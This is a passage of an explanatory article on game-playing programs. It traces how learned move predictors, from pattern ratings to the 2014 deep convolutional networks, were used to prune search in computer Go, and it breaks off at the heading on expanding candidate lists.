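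At 20 plies, Houdini 3 examined about 100 million positions on average. Perfect alpha-beta on a uniform tree with 35 moves per position would need about 5.5 million billion leaves. Some of the difference comes from recognising positions the program has already reached through a different order of moves, but Plaat and colleagues found that this reduced the minimal tree in chess by only a factor of about four at nine plies. The rest must come mostly from cutting lines short, so a nominal 20-ply search doesn't follow every line for 20 plies.

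Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to the Stockfish project. That is only two and a half times Deep Blue's speed in 1997. If each extra ply takes 5.9 times the work, the added speed would deepen the search by about half a ply. Yet Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or low-end computers, so its strength comes much more from better evaluation and more selective search than from speed. Its evaluation function is now a neural network, and the new version also adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search.

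Today's chess programs have features of both type A and type B but are still closer to type A, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's page *Claude Shannon*. The failures before the 1970s are therefore good evidence against discarding moves with a crude rule, but much weaker evidence against selection in general. They provide little evidence about a predictor that has learned from many expert games.

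### Could fast search have conquered Go?

In 2007 Hsu drew the opposite lesson from chess, predicting that a machine using essentially Deep Blue's method would play Go at world-champion level within ten years. Go programmers who belittled brute force reminded him of the chess programmers of forty years earlier.

To reduce the branching factor, he proposed combining alpha-beta with null-move pruning, applied repeatedly within its own shallower searches. He estimated that together they would reduce the effective branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of moves. For 250 moves, that is about 4, compared with about 6 for alpha-beta alone in chess. A twelve-ply search of Go would then examine roughly 16 million positions instead of 6 × 10<sup>28</sup>. On this estimate, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search twelve plies of Go without any learned patterns. Null moves are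 less risky in Go than in chess because passing is legal, although a shallow search can still overlook a slow threat.

Evaluation would take far more computation. Hsu estimated that deciding whether one group would live might require searching between 1,000 and a million positions, and that a board often had more than ten such problems, each able to affect its neighbours. He proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a move interfered with it. A program might then be able to judge a whole board by searching a million positions or fewer. New chips, hundreds of them working in parallel, and ten years of progress in hardware would provide the speed this required, roughly a million times Deep Blue's.

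Numenware's blog post *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that judging whether a group will live is as hard as choosing a move. It also argued that local fights affect one another in too many ways for stored results to be reused easily, and that Monte Carlo methods were more promising. The ladder shows why the objection about reuse is serious, since the program would have to know which distant stones matter before it could safely reuse a stored result.

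A small experiment by Alan Blair of the University of New South Wales supports the emphasis on evaluation. His 2009 manuscript, *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, describes a program with one neural network to evaluate positions and another to choose which moves to search. The program could evaluate 7,000 positions per second on the full-sized board, enough for a complete alpha-beta search three plies deep or a pruned search five plies deep.

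The five-ply search helped only after Blair corrected the evaluation network. On a server where Go programs play one another, the first version was rated about 850 both with the search and without it. Blair found that the network gave each useless liberty a small chance of becoming an eye, and when a doomed group had many of them, these chances added up until it appeared safe. After he corrected this and retrained both networks, the rating without search was still about 850, but the five-ply search raised it to 1050. These were weak programs, and the ratings had a margin of 50 points either way.

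Hsu's predicted date was more accurate than most. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which introduced the program that January, said experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two months later, within Hsu's deadline, but it used learned networks instead of the exhaustive search he had proposed. Its victory showed that a program could win without exhaustive search, but it doesn't prove that Hsu's machine would have failed.

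## How did programs learn move patterns from game records before deep networks?

Records of expert games contain millions of examples of good moves. Each example includes a position, the move the expert chose and the 250 or so legal moves the expert rejected. A program can't rely on looking up the current position, because after the opening the records seldom contain it. Each point can be black, white or empty, which gives about 10<sup>172</sup> possible arrangements of the board, and Harrison (2010), in *Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, observed that most positions in a collection of games almost never appear twice. The program also can't rely on a nearly identical position, because shifting one stone by one point can turn a live group into a dead one.

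Researchers described each legal move by a short list of features that recur in many positions, then used game records to learn how much each feature counts for or against a move.

### Describing a move

Most predictors used similar features. Some described what a move does, such as capturing stones or putting an enemy group in atari (leaving it with one liberty, so that it can be captured next turn). A move may also rescue one of the player's own groups from atari, or put one into atari, which is usually a blunder. Other features described where the move is, such as its distance from the edge, from the opponent's last move and from the player's own move before that.

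In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), Rémi Coulom, who wrote CrazyStone, measured the distance between two moves as the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap plus the larger of the two. A neighbouring point is then at distance 2, a diagonal one at 3, and a point two steps away in a straight line at 4. Counting steps along the lines would treat the last two as equally distant, although players use them for different purposes.

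Two of Coulom's features went beyond recognising shapes and required some looking ahead. One recorded whether a group in atari was caught in a ladder, since trying to rescue such a group is usually futile. The other recorded how often the player to move ended up owning the point in question over 63 random games played from the current position. A very high or very low count suggests that the point is already settled and a move there would be wasted.

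### Collecting the shapes

The remaining feature is the arrangement of stones around the move. In *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2006), Stern, Herbrich and Graepel collected these arrangements automatically from 181,000 professional games. They used 14 nested templates centred on the move, ranging from only the nearest points to the whole board. Each point in a template was black, white, empty or off the board, so the program could tell a shape at the edge from the same stones in the middle.

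The program treated rotations, reflections and colour-swapped versions of a shape as the same pattern. To store patterns compactly, it assigned a random 64-bit number to each possible state of each point, then combined the numbers matching a pattern into a single key. When a stone appeared or disappeared, the program could update the key without rereading the whole pattern.

With about 250 moves per game and 14 templates per move, the records held some 600 million patterns. Stern and colleagues kept only those that experts had played at least twice, which left 12 million. To judge a possible move, the program found the largest stored pattern that matched the stones around it. The program could store the same surroundings at several sizes, so it avoided Reitman's problem of deciding where a Go pattern ends.

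### From features to probabilities

The simplest way to score a pattern is to divide the number of times experts played it by the number of times they could have. This ignores the other moves available. A good shape scores badly if it tends to appear when a move elsewhere is more urgent. Coulom compared this to rating a player by the percentage of games won, regardless of the opponents.

Stern and colleagues took the alternatives to the expert's move into account. They gave each pattern a value and assumed that the expert plays the move with the highest value after adding random variation to allow for differences between players and positions. But they built the tactical features into the patterns, so each combination of shape and features needed its own value. Coulom pointed out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

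Coulom avoided this by giving each feature its own strength. He used the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies Elo ratings. If two players have strengths γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

γ<sub>1</sub> / (γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>).

In a contest between two or more players, each player's chance of winning is its share of their total strength, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four.

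In Coulom's version, every position is a contest between all the legal moves, and the winner is the move the expert played. Each move competes as a team of features, and its strength is the product of their strengths. A feature with a strength of 1 makes no difference, while one below 1 makes the move less likely. Here is an example with three legal moves and invented strengths:

| Move | Features and their strengths | Strength of the move | Probability |
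|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rescues a group from atari (10), next to the last move (4) | 10 × 4 = 40 | 40/50 = 80% |
| B | Makes a common shape (18), far from the last move (0.5) | 18 × 0.5 = 9 | 9/50 = 18% |
| C | Puts its own group in atari (0.25), next to the last move (4) | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 1/50 = 2% |

To learn the real strengths, Coulom's program starts with all of them at 1 and works out the probability of every legal move in the training games. For each feature, it adds up the probabilities of the moves that have it, which gives the number of times experts should have played such a move if the current strengths were right. It compares this with the number of times they did:

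new strength = old strength × (actual number ÷ predicted number).

If experts played moves with a certain feature 300 times and the current strengths predict 200, the program multiplies that feature's strength by 1.5. It repeats the process until the strengths stop changing much. A rare shape gains little strength from a move that also captured stones, because the capture already made the move likely.

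Coulom also gave each feature one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent of strength 1. Otherwise, a feature that appeared in none of the experts' moves would get a strength of zero. Since strengths multiply, it would rule out every move that had it, however good the move was in other ways.

These are some of the strengths the program learned:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Captures stones next to a group of the player's own that has just come under atari | 30.68 |
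| Rescues a group that has just come under atari | 11.37 |
| Tries to rescue such a group when it is caught in a ladder | 0.70 |
| Puts the player's own group in atari | 0.06 |
| Next to the previous move | 4.32 |
| At distance 17 or more from the previous move | 0.21 |
| On a point the player owned in 16 to 23 of the 63 random games | 2.41 |
| On a point the player owned in at most 7 of them | 0.04 |

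Coulom trained the model on just 652 games between strong amateurs on KGS, an internet Go server, using 16,780 common shapes. Training took about an hour. In 551 other games from the same server, the model's first choice matched the player's move 34.9 percent of the time.

Stern and colleagues had reached 34 percent with far more games and patterns. Their predictor was much better than Coulom's in the opening, where it often recognised the whole board and could predict entire standard sequences, but much worse in the middle of the game, where large patterns seldom recur. Coulom concluded that their system had memorised openings while his had learned more general rules. For pruning, an average raised by memorised openings is misleading, because predictions help a search most in positions that no one has played before.

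Shapes may also have contributed less than one would expect from their number. Harrison rebuilt Coulom's predictor with only about 1,400 shapes and two extra features, the number of stones captured and the move's relation to nearby friendly stones. Its accuracy on KGS games was almost as high, at 34.6 percent.

### How often was the expert's move on the list?

When a predictor is used for pruning, the expert's move only has to be among the moves the search keeps, not ranked first. The important measure is therefore top-*n* coverage, which is how often the expert's move is among the *n* highest-ranked moves.

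One of the earlier learned predictors was a small neural network that van der Werf (2004) described in *AI techniques for the game of Go*. He trained it on pairs of moves, each made up of a strong player's move and a randomly chosen move nearby. The network scored both moves, and training changed it only if the strong player's move did not outscore the other by a set margin. In 52 Japanese title games, the network ranked the professional's move first 25 percent of the time and in the top three 45 percent of the time. About ten years earlier, Martin Müller's program Explorer, which was not designed to predict moves, had ranked the move played in its top three about a third of the time.

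*Move Prediction in Go with the Maximum Entropy Method* (Araki, Yoshida and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that ranks moves in two stages. The system first ranks all legal moves by how often experts had played the matching patterns. It then reorders the top 20 with a second model, which also considers the four previous moves.

| Predictor | Test games | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
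| van der Werf | Professional | 25% | – | – | 80% |
| Stern and colleagues | Professional | 34% | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| Araki and colleagues | Professional | 33.9% | 60.5% | 69.5% | 77.2% |
| Coulom's method, rebuilt by Harrison | Professional | 30.1% | 58.5% | 69.3% | 80.3% |
| Coulom's method, rebuilt by Harrison | Strong amateur | 34.6% | 64.6% | 75.3% | 85.0% |

In the last two rows, the same method did 4.5 percentage points better on amateur games than on professional ones, so Coulom's 34.9 percent on amateur games doesn't show that his predictor was better than that of Stern and colleagues.

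The table also shows that higher first-choice accuracy does not guarantee better top-20 coverage. Van der Werf's network was nearly nine percentage points behind Araki and colleagues' system on first choices but ahead of it on the top 20. In a smaller test, Araki and colleagues found that adding the second stage raised first-choice accuracy from 21.1 to 28.2 percent but lowered top-20 coverage from 72.4 to 69.1 percent. The second stage only reordered the first stage's 20 moves, so the loss came from the first stage, which had only half the training games because the second stage used the rest. The version without the second stage was therefore better for pruning, despite its lower first-choice accuracy.

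Two later systems raised first-choice accuracy. In 2008, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair used a small convolutional network. This kind of network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the board, so it can learn a shape once and recognise it anywhere. According to Clark and Storkey, a typical version had a layer of fifteen 7×7 filters followed by a single 5×5 filter. One network reached 34 percent accuracy, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, reached 37 percent. The network learned its own shapes from the stones, as the much deeper networks of 2014 later did.

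Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme's *Move Prediction in Go* (2013) achieved the best result before 2014, just over 41 percent, by modelling interactions between features. In Coulom's model, a feature multiplies a move's strength by the same amount whatever the other features are, an assumption Coulom himself thought was probably wrong. Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme also gave each feature a short list of numbers. Their model compares the lists of two features to estimate how much better or worse they are together, even if the pair seldom occurs in the records. This improved on earlier predictors by 3 percent on average and by 5 percent in the middle and late game. The improvement may depend heavily on the data and features, because Xiao and Müller got only 30 to 31 percent from the same method in *Factorization Ranking Model for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2016).

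This coverage was too low for safe hard pruning. At 86 percent, the best top-20 figure in the table, pruning would keep every move in a line of ten needed moves only 22 percent of the time if errors are independent. Van der Werf's network had to keep about 100 moves to reach the 99 percent needed for a reliable ten-move line, and cutting 250 moves to 100 lets a search go only about 1.2 times as deep.

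However, every departure from the expert's choice counts as a failure in these figures, so they don't measure how often the list contained another move that was good enough.

### Following the last move

Part of the predictors' accuracy came from knowing where the opponent had just played. In Coulom's model, a move next to the previous one is about 20 times as strong as one far away, all else being equal. When Sutskever and Nair withheld the previous move from their network, its accuracy fell by more than a third, from 34.6 to 21.8 percent. Guessing among 250 moves would be right only 0.4 percent of the time, so the network had also learned something from the stones themselves.

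Experts often reply near the last move, so the hint helps predict their moves. It is less useful for deciding what to play because, apart from the ban on repetition, the best move depends only on the position and not on the order in which the stones were played. In the example with three moves, suppose the stones are the same but the opponent's last move was next to B and far from A and C. A's strength falls to 10 × 0.5 = 5 and B's rises to 18 × 4 = 72. The probability of A drops from 80 percent to about 6 percent, although the group it would rescue is in just as much danger as before.

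According to van der Werf, the distance to the last move dominated all other features in an early program by Herbert Enderton, and the program always played right next to the opponent's latest stone. Enderton had trained it to tell experts' moves from random moves anywhere on the board, and closeness to the last move is often enough to do that. Van der Werf expected less trouble with his own network because he took his random moves from the same area as the expert's. In his tests, leaving out the last move lowered the network's accuracy in telling expert moves from random ones by only 0.8 percentage points.

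Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of their networks' input because they wanted to find out what a network could learn about Go from the stones alone, and an expert's last move reveals some of the expert's judgement about where to play. They also expected that including previous moves would hurt play in real games, as Araki and colleagues had warned. A predictor trained on expert games learns that the last move was probably sensible and worth answering. When the predictor plays a game itself, the last move may be a weak opponent's mistake, and the move before that may be a mistake of its own.

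### Why good predictors played badly

The obvious way to test a move predictor as a player is to have it always play its first choice. Van der Werf's network played this way against GNU Go and lost every game. Araki and colleagues' system also lost to GNU Go. Players who tried Stern and colleagues' program, including some high dan players, estimated its strength at 10 to 15 kyu. Coulom called his predictor "terribly weak" as a player, and Clark and Storkey report that Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme's was not strong either.

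Van der Werf's network had looked much better in a test against people. He showed amateurs the positions from three games by strong players and asked them to choose between the move played and a random move nearby. Most random moves are easy to reject, and rejecting them is a small part of playing well. The network chose the move played 89.6 percent of the time. Two players ranked 2 kyu scored 89.3 and 92.9 percent, and a 15-kyu player scored 78.4 percent. By this measure the network was about as good as a strong kyu player.

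Prediction accuracy does not measure how serious a program's mistakes are. Araki and colleagues judged long stretches of their system's play in a loss to GNU Go to be "not bad", but they reported that at move 130 it mishandled a capture, at move 206 it misjudged whether a group would live, and at move 224 it failed to connect stones that needed connecting. GNU Go then cut those stones apart and killed some of them. A prediction score counts such a mistake as one wrong answer, the same as an opening move slightly different from the expert's, but in a game it can lose twenty stones and outweigh a hundred reasonable moves.

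A program can't easily avoid such mistakes by learning which moves are usual. A single distant stone can decide whether a group escapes, as in a ladder, so two positions with the same local features can require different moves. A player decides between them by reading out the sequence. Van der Werf and Stern's group both attributed their programs' weakness to tactical fights, and Stern's group planned to add the results of small local searches as features.

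Expert games contain few refutations of bad moves, which also handicaps a predictor that plays on its own, especially against weak opponents. Stern and colleagues noticed that their program seemed to play better against stronger opponents, whose moves looked more like those in its training games.

Van der Werf also tried having the network list its top moves and choosing among them himself, as a strong kyu player. Choosing from ten moves, he beat GNU Go while giving it up to five handicap stones. Choosing from twenty, he gave it nine stones and won by 57.5 points. He did not report results with a free choice of moves, so it is unclear how much the restriction weakened his play, and GNU Go was too weak to exploit every good move missing from the lists. Still, the network, which had lost every game on its own, listed enough good moves for someone who could read out the fights to win easily.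 Van der Werf had no suitable search program to take over his part. Coulom had one, CrazyStone, and he used his predictor to choose which moves it would search first, adding less likely ones as the search went on.

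## What did the deep networks of 2014 show?

In December 2014, two groups independently reported networks that predicted experts' moves better than earlier programs and, unlike those programs, also played well. Clark and Storkey's best network had eight layers, and the one Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) described in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* had twelve. Both networks easily beat GNU Go without search.

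### From stones to probabilities

A convolutional network receives the position as a stack of 19 by 19 grids called planes, each recording one fact about every point. Clark and Storkey used eight. Three hold the stones of the player to move, sorted by whether their group has one liberty, two, or at least three, and three do the same for the opponent. The seventh marks any point that the simple ko rule forbids. The eighth marks the area beyond the edge of the board, because the filters extend past the edge and the area outside would otherwise look like empty points.

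Each filter in the first layer has a 7×7 square of weights for each input plane. The program centres the filter on a point, multiplies each input under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Repeating this at all 361 points with the same weights produces a new plane, with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Clark and Storkey's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 planes, and the second layer applies its own filters to them.

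Each layer widens the area that can affect a result. A 7×7 filter reaches three points in every direction, and each of the six layers of 5×5 filters that follow adds two more. After seven layers, a result can depend on stones 15 points away. The eighth layer connects every point to every other. Maddison and colleagues used 5×5 filters in the first layer and 3×3 filters in the rest, which gave their 12-layer network a reach of 14 points. Their three-layer versions had a reach of only five or six, which is too short to cover a large group or a ladder that crosses the board.

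The last layer gives each point a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If point *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>*s*</sup> over all points).

Three moves with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. This is the same as Coulom's contest between moves, with e<sup>*s*</sup> as a move's strength. Coulom calculated the strength from a list of features, whereas a deep network calculates it through many layers of weights, all learned from the games. During training, the program takes a small batch of positions at a time and adjusts every weight slightly to make the experts' moves more probable.

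### Clark and Storkey's experiment

Clark and Storkey trained one network on 81,000 professional games and another on 86,000 games between strong players on the KGS server, where people generally play much faster. Each collection provided about 16.5 million positions, each paired with the move played, and Clark and Storkey set aside 8 percent for testing. Training took four days on a single graphics card.

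If the board is reflected, the best move is reflected with it. A network can learn this from rotated and reflected copies of every position, but training on all eight versions of each would have taken almost a month. Clark and Storkey instead built the symmetry into the network by forcing weights to be equal if a reflection would swap their places. This leaves a 5×5 filter with six independent weights rather than 25, and the whole network with about an eighth as many as before.

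They trained a smaller, five-layer network on the professional games, leaving out one design choice at a time to measure how much each contributed.

| Left out | Accuracy | Average rank of the expert's move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.77% | 7.50 |
| Ko plane | 36.55% | 7.59 |
| Edge plane | 36.81% | 7.64 |
| Excluding illegal points during training | 36.31% | 7.66 |
| Liberty counts | 35.65% | 7.89 |
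| Tied weights | 34.95% | 8.32 |
| Everything above except liberty counts | 34.48% | 8.36 |
| Everything above | 33.45% | 8.76 |

Tying the weights helped most, followed by the liberty counts. The edge plane made almost no difference to accuracy but moved the expert's choice slightly higher in the ranking, which matters more for pruning.

The full network predicted 41.1 percent of moves in the professional games and 44.4 percent in the KGS games. The best earlier predictors had reached 37 and 41 percent, but they used the previous moves as input, which Clark and Storkey's network did not. Sutskever and Nair's network is a fairer comparison because it predicted 21.8 percent of moves without the previous move. Clark and Storkey's network predicted nearly twice as many from the stones alone, though on a newer version of the game collection. It was less than one percentage point more accurate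 on its training games than on the test games, so it had memorised little.

The network gave the professionals' moves an average rank of 5.9. It ranked 41 percent of them first, so the rest had an average rank of about nine. The expert's move was often the network's second or third choice, but sometimes it was not among the first 40. Clark and Storkey thought that a human expert with 40 guesses would practically always include the right move, though they didn't test any people, and concluded that the network had not reached human level. The misses are a problem for hard pruning because a program that kept only 40 moves in every position would sometimes discard a professional's choice. The network was also less accurate in the complicated middle of the game than at the beginning or end.

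The networks played their most probable legal move. They had not learned when to pass, so Clark and Storkey made them pass whenever their opponent did. In matches of 200 games, the full networks won 85 to 91 percent against GNU Go, depending on the training games and the scoring rules. The five-layer network won 67 to 71 percent. Against Fuego, which had ten seconds per move, the full networks won 12 and 14 percent. Clark and Storkey judged the networks to be about 4 to 5 kyu, based on the estimated ranks of the opponents. A person normally needs years of study to reach that level.

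### The larger network

Maddison and colleagues trained their network on 29.4 million pairs of positions and moves from 160,000 KGS games, using 50 graphics processors in parallel. Huang announced the results in a mailing-list thread named after the paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Huang, 2014). In the thread, the programmer Hugh Perkins estimated that renting enough hardware to train the network would cost about $2,000, compared with $125 for Clark and Storkey's.

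The 12-layer network had 36 input planes. They encoded stones, liberties, legality, how recently moves had been played, how many stones a move would capture, how many liberties it would leave, and whether it would capture a group in a ladder. Maddison and colleagues found that the ladder plane helped only slightly.

Nine of the planes gave the rank of the player to move, so the network could learn from the many training games between weaker dan players without always playing at their level. With the same weights, the network won 49 percent of its games against a ten-layer network trained without ranks when the rank was set to 1 dan, and 68 percent when it was set to 9 dan.

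Maddison and colleagues also tested networks of different sizes against GNU Go. For comparison, they included Clark and Storkey's KGS network, a human player, and the move predictor from the MCTS program Aya, which played without search.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters per layer | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
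| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers, up to 64 filters | 44.4% | 86% |
| Aya | 38.8% | 6% |
| Human, 6 dan | 52% | 100% |

The largest improvement came from adding filters to a three-layer network. Increasing the number of layers from three to twelve then reduced losses from 38 percent of games to 3 percent. Within this series, the networks that predicted moves better also played better, which had not been a safe assumption with earlier predictors.

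The human was Huang himself, and his 52 percent had a margin of error of 5.8 points. His co-author David Silver said he was tired when he took the test. The network was therefore about as good as a 6-dan player at guessing moves, but that doesn't mean it played as well as one. Many of the moves came from players weaker than Huang, so the best prediction was sometimes a move he would not have played himself.

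The network's results against other programs give a better idea of its strength. MoGo, Pachi and Fuego all use MCTS.

| Opponent | Playouts per move | Games won by the 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |

These were newer versions of Fuego than the one Clark and Storkey had used. Huang's network won 33 percent of its games against that older version with ten seconds per move, even though his faster computer gave Fuego more playouts. His network was clearly the stronger of the two, but an MCTS program with enough time still beat it.

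### Did symmetry and previous moves matter?

Tying weights raised the accuracy of Clark and Storkey's five-layer network by almost two percentage points. Maddison and colleagues found a gain of one point with three layers (from 43.3 to 44.3 percent) and none with six (49.6 percent without tying, 49.4 with it). Network size may explain only part of this difference, because Maddison and colleagues also trained on randomly rotated and reflected positions. Even their untied networks could therefore learn the symmetry from examples, whereas Clark and Storkey's untied network was not trained this way.

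Another option is to average over the board's symmetries. In *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Barratt and Pan (2019) used a 23-layer network with untied weights and combined its predictions for all eight symmetric versions of each position. It predicted 47 percent of moves in professional games, although its input also included the previous moves.

The effect of giving a network the previous moves as input is harder to assess. Clark and Storkey expected it to harm play. Maddison and colleagues included previous moves, but Huang confirmed on the mailing list that the team had never measured the effect. Silver guessed that Clark and Storkey's network would have reached nearly 50 percent accuracy with this information.

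The results against GNU Go allow a rough check. Clark and Storkey's network, which reached 44.4 percent accuracy without using previous moves, won about as often as the six-layer network that reached 51.2 percent using them. If Silver was right, previous moves added five or six percentage points of accuracy but made little difference to playing strength.

The same adjustment helps explain a more extreme contrast. Clark and Storkey's five-layer network predicted 36.8 percent of moves and beat GNU Go in about 70 percent of games, while the smallest Google network predicted 37.5 percent and won 3.4 percent. But the five-layer figure is for professional games, which were about three points harder to predict than KGS games, and was measured without previous moves as input. Allowing for both would raise it to about 46 percent, close to the accuracy of the three-layer network that won 62 percent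 of its games. The networks differ in design and training data, so this comparison can't rule out a modest effect on play in either direction.

Petr Baudiš, one of Pachi's authors, argued on the mailing list that people also rely on the last move when they read out a sequence. But in a program's search, the last move is often one that no expert would play.

### What could a search do with these predictions?

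The most important result for pruning is that the expert's move was among the 12-layer network's ten most probable moves 94 percent of the time. Coulom's method had reached 75 percent on strong amateurs' games. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, the chance of keeping every move in a line of ten needed moves rises from 6 percent to 54 percent, which is still too low for safe hard pruning.

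Maddison and colleagues noted that a short list of moves could reduce the search, but they did not try discarding the rest. Clark and Storkey did not use a search, so neither group measured the effects of hard pruning.

The network's speed would have limited such a search. It took 0.15 seconds to process 128 positions, or about 850 per second. A four-ply search that keeps ten moves at every position needs predictions for 1,111 positions (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), which would take 1.3 seconds. A six-ply search needs 111,111, which would take more than two minutes, although alpha-beta would reduce both figures. The program would also need a way to score the final positions, because neither network had learned to judge who was winning. Jonas Kahn suggested on the mailing list in January 2015 that someone train a network to do this and combine it with alpha-beta.

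Maddison and colleagues tried soft pruning with MCTS. Their search ran about 47,000 playouts per second, too fast to wait for the network at every position. It therefore continued while the graphics processor ran the network, then used the network's probabilities to guide its choice of moves once they were ready. This program beat the network playing without search in 68 percent of games with 10,000 playouts per move, and in 87 percent with 100,000.

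This shows that searching improved on the network's first choice. Testing whether patterns helped the search requires the opposite comparison, between a search with the network and the same search without it. A participant in the mailing-list thread asked Huang whether he had made that comparison, but Huang's reply gave no result. The matches against other programs provide only indirect evidence. With 100,000 playouts, Fuego beat the bare network in 87.5 percent of games and Pachi beat it in 89 percent, so by this measure the new combination was no better than existing programs. However, its playouts were very simple, based only on 3×3 patterns, and the network may have made up for that weakness.

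Hideki Kato, another participant, doubted that better predictions would help much. He argued that the strength of an MCTS program depends mainly on whether its playouts are correct, especially about which groups live, and that prior knowledge of good moves "helps a little". Maddison and colleagues were more optimistic. Their network sometimes seemed to misjudge whether large groups were alive, but they expected Monte Carlo search to be good at such whole-board questions. Kato and Maddison's group disagreed about how well playouts judge life and death, and a single match against the network without search could not settle this.

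### Expert moves and best moves

A search that kept every move experts played could still prune the best moves. Erik van der Werf, whose own network had predicted 25 percent of professional moves, found the new networks' high accuracy "a bit suspicious". He had expected most positions to offer many equally good moves, which would limit how often anyone could guess the one played. He wondered whether players mostly repeat the same patterns.

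Later results suggest that such a limit exists and that the 2014 network was already close to it. In Carlson's Go experiment, the KataGo network trained to imitate people predicted 52 to 56 percent of moves by strong amateurs and professionals. The test games differ from those used in 2014, but a decade of progress in Go programs had not made human moves much more predictable. In some of the remaining errors, the network must have preferred one good move while the expert played another, so these errors are harmless for pruning.

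Other errors would do harm. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to search middle-game positions from strong amateurs' games on KGS, excluding positions where the result was already clear. The amateurs had played KataGo's preferred move only 39.5 percent of the time. Carlson used a weaker KataGo network and a different search, and found a similar rate for professionals, about a third. Many of the other moves may have been almost as good, but a network trained on such games learns what strong players usually do, and it can give a low rank to a better move that they tend to overlook.

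Coverage of the best moves could therefore have been higher or lower than 94 percent. Measuring it directly would have required a judge much stronger than the players, and no program in 2014 was strong enough. Barratt and Pan later checked informally, using the games between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, one of the world's best players. They reported that only a couple of the moves by either side fell outside their network's top ten, but they did not say how many moves they checked or whether the moves it missed mattered.

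## How can a search favour likely moves without losing unlikely good ones?

The larger network of 2014 had the expert's move among its first ten choices 94 percent of the time. A program that searches only those ten does much less work, but it sometimes discards a good move. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that generations of minimax researchers, himself included, made sure their programs tried every move, because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search skipped some moves by design and still worked much better than minimax in Go.

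On a large board, though, MCTS spreads itself too thin. Its standard rule for choosing which move to visit next, called UCT, picks the move with the highest

*v* + *C*√(ln *N* / *n*).

Here *v* is the move's win rate so far, *n* is its number of visits, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *C* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. A move with no visits has an unlimited bonus, so the search tries every move once before it tries any move twice. With 250 moves in each position, trying every reply to every first move takes 62,500 visits. Programs have used learned patterns to avoid this, with methods ranging from a fixed list of candidates to a mild preference for likely moves.

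### A fixed short list

Darkforest, a program developed at Facebook, used a fixed list of candidate moves. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-Term Prediction*, trained its network to predict the next three moves from a single position, including the opponent's reply. The program used only the first prediction during play. Training on the other two was meant to teach the network about plans as well as immediate moves, and it raised the network's win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

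Darkforest's best version, playing without search, beat Pachi in 72.6 percent of games when Pachi had 100,000 playouts per move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11 percent. Much of this difference probably came from size, because Darkforest's network had three times as many filters in most layers. A smaller version with about as many weights as Maddison and colleagues' network was roughly as strong against Pachi with 10,000 playouts. Against people on the KGS server, the full-sized network held a stable rank of 3 dan without search. Its mistakes were mostly local, such as failing to make two eyes for a large group.

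To correct such mistakes, Tian and Zhu added a search with a strict limit on candidates:

1. The network gives every move in a new position a probability, and the program sorts the moves from most to least likely.
2. The program accepts moves from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to more than 80 percent or the list reaches a maximum length.
3. UCT chooses among the accepted moves. It ignores their probabilities and never returns to the others.

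They tried maximum lengths of 20, 5 and 3, with 1,000 playouts per move. These are the results for their strongest network:

| Longest list allowed | Wins against the same network without search | Wins against Pachi, 10,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 94.3% |
| 20 moves | 62.8% | 95.2% |
| 5 moves | 68.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 moves | 79.2% | 99.2% |

Shorter lists of candidate moves did better, partly because 1,000 playouts are so few. With three moves per position, 1,000 playouts spread evenly can reach all 729 positions six plies ahead. With twenty, they can cover the 400 positions two plies ahead but not the 8,000 at three. Forcing the program to keep at least two candidates, even when the network gave one a probability above 80 percent, made it much weaker.

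But a match against the same network is an easy test for a short list, because the opponent always plays the network's first choice, which is always on the list. A human opponent can play a move that the list omits. This may explain why a limit of two moves did even better than three against the bare network but worse in the version that played on KGS.

That version used three candidates for the first 140 moves and five after that. With 75,000 playouts per move, it reached a stable 5 dan, level with the best programs of the time except AlphaGo. Tian and Zhu reported that the list sometimes left out the one local move that would save or kill a group, and that the program sometimes played elsewhere when a close fight needed an answer. More playouts could not correct this, because the search had no way to reach the missing move.

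### A list that grows

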